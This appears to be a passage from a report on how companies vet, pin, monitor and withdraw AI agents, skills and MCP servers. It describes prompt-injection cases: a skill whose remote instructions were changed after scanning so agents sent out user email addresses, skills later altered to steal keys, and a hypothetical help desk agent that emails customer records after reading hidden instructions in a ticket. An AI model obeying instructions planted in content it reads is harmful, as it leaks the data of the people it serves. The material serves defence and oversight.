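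Marketplaces differ widely in what they require of publishers. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require a GitHub login, while Skills.sh requires no login and adds a skill automatically when someone installs it with the site's command-line tool. They also found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that depended on seven abandoned GitHub projects whose names a stranger could have taken over, so a familiar project name doesn't prove who controls the files.

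Verification can expose impostors like the publisher of the fake Postmark server, but it reveals much less about the quality of a publisher's work. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer. The skill was genuine, but it could also take commands through Telegram, which it didn't properly disclose, and it set no clear limits on who could send them. ClawScan flagged it as suspicious.

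### Where human reviewers help most

People can judge whether a skill's actions make sense for its stated purpose, which scanners struggle to do. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, manual review found that only 157 of the 762 skills that showed a warning sign were malicious. Labeling all 762 as malicious would have been wrong about four times in five.

An open registry can't give every submission this much attention. ClawHub grew by about 32,000 listings in the 91 days to 22 June, according to Xiong and Zhang, or roughly 350 a day. At half an hour per skill, reviewing them would take 22 people working eight hours a day, weekends included, not counting updates. OpenClaw instead combines staff review with automatic checks, user reports and daily checks for signs of abusive publishing. It can hide a publisher's listings or ban the account. This is a reasonable use of a small staff, but most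 skills with a "Pass" have probably never had a human reviewer.

A company has a much easier job because it needs to review only the skills it wants to use. It can run the same kind of scan as the marketplace, using the software OpenClaw released as *ClawScan* (2026), and add a scanner that ClawHub doesn't use. It can also have someone read the files. In the collection that Koc and colleagues studied, half of the clean skills had instructions shorter than 4,000 characters, about two pages, and only a fifth of all skills came with other files. For a skill that will handle customer records, a reviewer can read the instructions and ask the publisher about anything the task doesn't explain.

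## After approval: updates, staged release, monitoring and withdrawal

A reviewer who reads a skill's files or tests an agent checks only one version on one day. Suppose a company approves the finance director's budget agent because it uses a service account that can open only the budget folder. A week later, a colleague saves the salary file in that folder. Nobody has edited the agent, but a junior employee can now ask it for everyone's pay.

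Agents can change in several ways, and some of them leave no trace where an administrator would look:

| What changes | Who can change it | Where the change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools and uploaded files | the builder and anyone with editing rights | the agent's version history |
| The model | the builder, or the company that provides the model | the version history, or the provider's announcements |
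| Documents the agent looks up | anyone who can save to the folder | the file system's log |
| An MCP server | the server's developer | often nowhere that users can see |
| A web page that a skill refers to | whoever controls the page | nowhere in the skill |

### AIR's test in June 2026

The security company AIR tested what happens when outside content changes after a scan. It built a fake skill, advertised as making web pages with one of Google's design tools. According to The Hacker News (2026), every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe. The skill's own files contained nothing harmful, but they relied on a web page that AIR controlled. AIR changed the page after many people had installed the skill. Agents that followed the new instructions sent AIR their user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

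Nobody has confirmed that number, and AIR had a reason to make the problem look large because it was about to launch a marketplace for skills. The method is better established. The Hacker News points out that the scanners examine only the files they receive, and that others have demonstrated the same weakness. A more accurate scanner would not have helped much, because the page was harmless when the scan took place.

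Attackers also change skills after publication. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code that steals passwords and keys. Zenity Labs, which found the altered skills, counted 1.7 million downloads for one family of them, though the number of victims may be much smaller.

Outside content can become dangerous even if a skill's author has done nothing wrong. Developers often include an invented web address in their instructions as an example. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that 349 skills contain such addresses, which now lead to scams. An agent would be affected only if it followed the address, but a reviewer would probably have ignored an obvious placeholder.

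### How often tools and skills change

The published information about most MCP servers rarely changes, but for a minority it changes often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that about 12% of entries changed within 30 days. Three-quarters of the servers with enough observations had no changes, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

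Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 51% of the 8,900 servers in the same registry that had published more than one version had changed their description, software packages or internet address. This looks much higher than Bharti's figure because it excludes servers with only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, it is 21% over up to eleven months, which is compatible with Bharti's result.

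Most of the changes were probably harmless. The most common was a new description, which may only correct a typo. But 370 servers kept their name while moving their online service to a different host, and the protocol does not notify users who have already installed the server. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but if an attacker took over a server and redirected its traffic, the change would look the same in the registry.

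Servers that changed while keeping the same identifiers also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The changes didn't necessarily cause the problems, since a careless developer might produce both. An administrator could still look more closely at servers that change often without explanation.

Neither study shows how often tools change, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools servers first offered with their latest versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% and withdrawn 22.1%. An agent approved a few months ago may therefore have a rather different set of tools today.

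Skills also vary in how much they change. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills in GitHub projects and found that most revisions changed a rule or procedure, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as changes in wording. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software engineering skills on ClawHub had never been updated. A skill with only one version is easier to review, but its author may never fix any problems in it.

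### Who can publish an update

Microsoft requires anyone who updates an Agent Builder agent in the company catalogue to submit it again, and says each submission starts a new review before the new version becomes available. This stops a builder from getting a harmless agent approved and then adding a connector to the customer database without another review. But security fixes wait in the same queue as everything else, where some requests have waited for months. The rule doesn't cover the version people open through a shared link.

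In ChatGPT, anyone with editing rights to a workspace agent can publish a new version, and the owner can give these rights to a whole group. OpenAI reserves some changes for the owner, such as making the agent available to the whole company. If the agent is active in Slack, only the owner can add or update its apps. But OpenAI does not describe a second approval for new versions, so a company that reviewed the first version has to watch for later ones itself.

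ChatGPT also keeps earlier versions, which editors can preview and publish again. This is the quickest way to fix a bad edit, but it doesn't recall an email, remove the salary file from a folder or replace a stolen password.

OpenAI is stricter about changes to MCP servers. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, when an administrator approves a server for the company, ChatGPT saves a "frozen" copy of the server's tools and inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. Administrators on the Enterprise plan can see what changed in each existing tool, and new tools are off by default.

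This arrangement can make an agent fail if the developer changes a tool so that it no longer matches the saved copy. ChatGPT does not notify the administrator, who may learn of the problem only when an employee complains. A failed request is better than an unreviewed tool, but a company with many servers should check regularly for pending updates.

The public plugin directory has a similar rule. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to one tool's description had not appeared in ChatGPT. The answer was that the developer had to submit a new version for review.

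The saved copy covers what a tool is supposed to do and what inputs it accepts, but not the program that carries out the task. Requests still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in another forum discussion, *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. A developer could therefore leave the description "look up a customer" unchanged and start storing a copy of every lookup.

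### Pinning a version

Version pinning means setting an agent's software to use one exact version of a component until someone approves another. A version number alone is weak protection, because a publisher may be able to replace the files without changing the number. A content fingerprint, or hash, is safer. It is a short code calculated from a file's content, and changing even one letter in the file produces a different code. The company stores the fingerprints of the files it reviewed, and the agent's software loads only files that match them.

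This would have blocked the fake Postmark server's malicious update, but it wouldn't have stopped AIR's test, because that skill's files never changed. A company can reduce that risk by saving an approved copy of any outside instructions the skill needs and blocking the agent from fetching others.

Pinning also fails if a tool depends on a service that its publisher can change. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers stayed the same. The researchers don't say that any of the changes were malicious.

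Their own method is to record a tool's answers when the company approves it, and later repeat some of the requests and compare the answers. In one experiment, they replaced tools with altered copies that had the same descriptions. The check reduced the number of tasks with corrupted information from 15 of 16 to nine. It can't detect a tool that gives the right answer while also sending the data to someone else, and it is difficult to use with tools whose answers naturally change, such as weather forecasts.

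The agent's software also has to enforce the pin correctly. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that let changed plugins bypass pinning in four popular coding agents. Users need to update the agent itself to fix it.

Pinning a component also preserves its faults, and a company that never updates it will miss security fixes. Someone therefore has to be responsible for reviewing new versions, with a faster process for urgent fixes.

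### When a change needs another review

A company that repeated the whole review after every corrected spelling mistake would soon give up. It can instead compare the agent's new permissions with the ones it approved. Let P be the set of permissions in the approved version and P′ the set in the new one. If

P′ ⊆ P

the new version has no permission that the old one lacked, and a quick check may be enough. Otherwise, a reviewer should examine the additions and how they combine with the rest. Permission to send email, for instance, would complete the lethal trifecta in an agent that already reads customer records and outside messages.

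Some changes need a review even if the permissions stay the same. These include switching from end-user credentials to a shared account, adding a large group of users, changing the model, and referring to a new outside website. For a new model, the reviewer can repeat the tests with hostile documents, because the old results are weak evidence of how the new model will respond.

A program can watch for such changes. In ChatGPT, it could calculate a fingerprint of each approved agent's exported configuration and alert a reviewer when the fingerprint changes. Bharti recommends the same approach for registry entries, along with periodic checks of all entries. In Bharti's data, rechecking just the 5% of entries that had changed most in the past would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

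The workload seems manageable. At the typical rate in that study, a company that uses 50 servers would see about five changed entries a week, and a changed description about once every ten days. These are averages, so a company that uses one of the very active servers could see many more. The program has to calculate fingerprints exactly the same way each time. In one of Bharti's checks, a difference in how two programs handled blank spaces produced 34 false alarms among 781 entries.

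### Releasing to 200 people first

Staged release means giving an agent to a small group first and widening access only if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft's tools allow this. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) explains that administrators can make an agent available to chosen users and groups. In ChatGPT, an owner can share an agent with one group, so they could test an update by duplicating the agent and sharing the changed copy with a pilot group while everyone else keeps the old one.

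Suppose that 200 people use a new agent for seven days, and that each has a 0.2% chance per day of noticing a certain fault. That makes 1,400 user-days. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one person notices is

1 − 0.998^1400 ≈ 94%

A smaller audience limits the exposure after the first report, but not the average exposure before it, which is 500 user-days here. If the company needs another day to withdraw the agent, 10,000 users add 10,000 user-days, for a total of about 10,500. The pilot group adds 200, for a total of about 700.

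Rare faults are much harder to find. In the earlier example of an unsafe agent, each user started two runs a day, one run in 5,000 did harm, and users reported one harmful run in ten. The chance of a report is then 0.004% per user-day, so the same pilot has only about a 5% chance of producing one. Raising that chance to 94% would take 70,000 user-days, which is all 10,000 people in the company using the agent for a week.

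A pilot may also end before problems appear. An agent that prepares invoices could fail only at the end of the month, and a malicious publisher can wait until the wider release to cause harm. AIR changed its page after many people had installed the skill, so a small early trial would have shown nothing unusual.

A pilot can miss harm that affects only a few people. If an attack works only on 20 of the company's 10,000 employees, such as its senior finance staff, a random pilot group of 200 has about a one in three chance of including any of them. A pilot made up entirely of support staff would include none. The company can improve its chances of catching such an attack by choosing pilot users from every department that will use the agent, and by using test accounts that imitate those of senior staff without exposing their real data.

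Users also can't report problems they can't see. Ordinary use of McKinsey's Lilli could not have shown its first 200 users a flaw like the one CodeWall reported. Someone should therefore read the agent's logs during a pilot, as well as its users' complaints.

### What logs and alerts show

OpenAI's compliance logs record when each run starts, finishes or fails. They also include the agent's messages, its requests to connected apps, the skills it uses, and what it reads from or writes to memory. Each log file covers about ten minutes, and companies can feed the files into the security software they already use.

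A record is useful only if someone has decided what to look for in it, and the pilot can provide a baseline. If the help desk agent normally reads 30 customer records per employee per day, a program could raise an alert at 300. It could also raise one when the agent emails a domain it never contacted during the pilot, or when an editor publishes a version no reviewer has approved.

Events can take half an hour to appear in the logs, so the logs can help shorten a long incident but can't prevent a theft as quick as the one at Cloudflare.

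According to Microsoft, Microsoft Defender keeps an inventory of Copilot Studio agents, raises alerts from their audit logs once a company has set this up, and can block a suspicious action while an agent is running. Of these, only blocking could stop a three-minute export. In an example from Pozin and Baroudi, an agent misuses its access to an email server, and Defender can block the email and alert the security team. Microsoft still described the blocking feature as a preview in May 2026 and gave no figures for how many attacks it stops or how often it blocks legitimate work.

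The ready-made Defender searches that find agents that run on their makers' accounts can also list agents that require no login or that send email to recipients the model chooses. Microsoft's help desk agent would appear in such a list. But someone has to run these searches, and a badly configured agent can gain thousands of users before that happens.

Inventories and logs also have gaps. Microsoft says the Microsoft 365 admin center shows draft agents only if they come from Copilot Studio. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) found that the event logs of Claude Code and Codex record which skill an agent used but not which revision. After an incident, an investigator might know that 500 employees used a skill without knowing how many had the malicious version. A company that pins its skills can fill this gap by recording which version each group had on each day.

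### Ways to withdraw an agent

The main methods of withdrawal stop different things, and an administrator may need several of them:

| Action | What it does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block, in Microsoft 365 | stops everyone in the company from using the agent | access outside Copilot Chat, for some types of agent |
| Quarantine, in Copilot Studio | leaves the agent visible but stops anyone from using it | the accounts and servers it used |
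| Unpublish, in ChatGPT | takes the agent out of the company directory | possibly access through links, groups or Slack |
| Uninstall | removes the agent from users who had it installed | the agent itself |
| Delete | permanently removes the agent | its accounts in other systems, and any copies |
| Revoke credentials | stops the agent from getting new access to other systems | access tokens that have not expired |

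Blocking is a good first step because an administrator can reverse it, but it doesn't work equally well for every agent. Microsoft says blocking an agent made in SharePoint or Foundry, its platform for developers, affects only Copilot Chat. According to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*, a blocked SharePoint agent remains available in SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams.

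Quarantine is also reversible. To quarantine an agent, an administrator sends a command with the identifiers of the agent and its environment, so it helps to have both written down in advance. Microsoft warns that the command doesn't work on its older "classic" chatbots: it returns a success message, but the chatbot stays available. After any withdrawal, someone should open the agent from an ordinary employee's account and check that it no longer works.

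Deleting an agent can be a poor choice during an emergency, because an investigator may need its files to find out what happened. When an administrator deletes an Agent Builder agent, Microsoft 365 permanently deletes both the agent and its files. The agent can take up to 24 hours to disappear from every user's list, but people can't use it during that time.

Removing an add-on from a marketplace only stops new installations. The files of a skill or a local MCP server stay on users' computers, as they did with Amazon's tampered extension and the fake Postmark server. Plugins that run under a company's control are easier to withdraw. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT administrators can disable up to 25 plugins at a time.

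Deleting an agent may not cancel its credentials. When an agent logs in to another system, it usually receives an access token that expires, often after about an hour. Many systems accept the token until then without checking whether the agent still exists. Some agents also hold a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens for weeks or months. An attacker who has copied these tokens can keep using them after the agent is deleted, while they remain valid. The company therefore has to cancel the tokens in the system that issued them and change any passwords or keys that the agent used.

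If an agent has its own identity in Entra, an administrator can disable that identity so that the agent gets no new tokens. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also describes rules that do this for every agent identity in the company at once. This could stop an attack spreading through many agents, but it would also stop agents that work properly. Microsoft recommends first running the rules in a mode that only reports what they would block. A company should do this before an emergency, when it has time to read the results.

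Even the company-wide rule may miss agents made in earlier versions of Copilot Studio, because they may be registered as ordinary applications. An agent that uses its maker's account or a database password can also keep that access when its own identity is disabled. The company therefore needs a list of the accounts and keys that each published agent uses.

### Agents that nobody uses or owns

An agent that nobody has used for months is called dormant. It can be dangerous because its login and connectors may still work, and nobody is likely to notice if an attacker starts using it. An agent is ownerless if its owner has left the company or no longer has an active account. It may have thousands of users, but nobody is responsible for fixing it.

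Microsoft's Defender researchers provide searches for published agents with no activity for 30 days and for agents whose owners' accounts are disabled. They also provide searches for unused actions and for old connections that still rely on the maker's login. An agent in daily use may contain one of these, such as a connector that its builder added for a test and forgot.

After thirty days without use, it is reasonable to ask an agent's owner whether anyone still needs it, but too soon to delete it automatically. An agent that helps with annual tax forms would be dormant for most of the year. The company could ask the owner first, then quarantine the agent and wait for complaints, and delete it after a few months if there are none. If the company wants to keep an annual agent, it can disable the agent's login until the next tax season.

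Agent 365 may eventually automate some of this work. Besides the rule that reassigns ownerless agents, Pozin and Baroudi mention possible rules for expiring inactive agents or blocking risky ones, but the first set of rules included neither.

An agent can still be unsafe after it gets a new owner. In Microsoft 365, the new owner receives full editing rights and access to the files the previous owner uploaded, which may include documents the new owner shouldn't see. The new owner may also know nothing about how the agent works. After a transfer, the new owner should therefore do a short review to confirm that people still need the agent and replace any connection that uses the previous owner's account. If nobody will take over the agent, the company should withdraw it.

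### Withdrawing the help desk agent

Suppose that Microsoft's hypothetical help desk agent went live in its unsafe form, with a fixed database account behind its MCP server and permission to email anyone. A company that had prepared for this might withdraw it as follows, though the times are only illustrative:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | An employee asks the agent about a ticket that contains hidden instructions, and the agent emails customer records to an outside address. |
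| 10:25 | The email appears in the logs, and a rule that looks for unfamiliar recipients alerts the administrator on duty. |
| 10:35 | The administrator quarantines the agent, and a colleague confirms that it no longer answers. |
| 10:40 | A database administrator disables the account that the MCP server uses and closes its open sessions. |
| 10:45 | The administrator cancels the agent's email connection and disables its identity in Entra. |
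| 11:00 | The security team saves the agent's configuration and logs, then searches for other agents that use the same MCP server. |
| 11:45 | The last access tokens expire, if they were valid for an hour. |
| 12:00 | The company tells support staff what to use instead and begins to work out which customers the leak affected. |

Quarantine comes first because it is quick and stops other employees from triggering the same instructions. But it doesn't affect the MCP server, which an attacker might be able to reach directly. Disabling the database account closes that route. If other programs use the same account, they will stop working too, so the administrator may hesitate. Giving the agent its own account avoids this problem.

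Withdrawing the agent limits how many more records leave, but none of these steps retrieves the ones emailed at 10:00. Real-time blocking might have stopped that email, and a rule against outside recipients would have stopped it without having to recognise an attack. If the alert had gone to a mailbox that someone reads at nine each morning, the agent would have kept running for almost another day.

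The company can practise the procedure with a harmless agent and time each step. The slowest step may be finding the person who can disable the database account. Once the builder has fixed the help desk agent by adding a login, narrowing its view of the database and limiting its email, the agent should go through review as a new submission and be released again, first to a few members of the support team.
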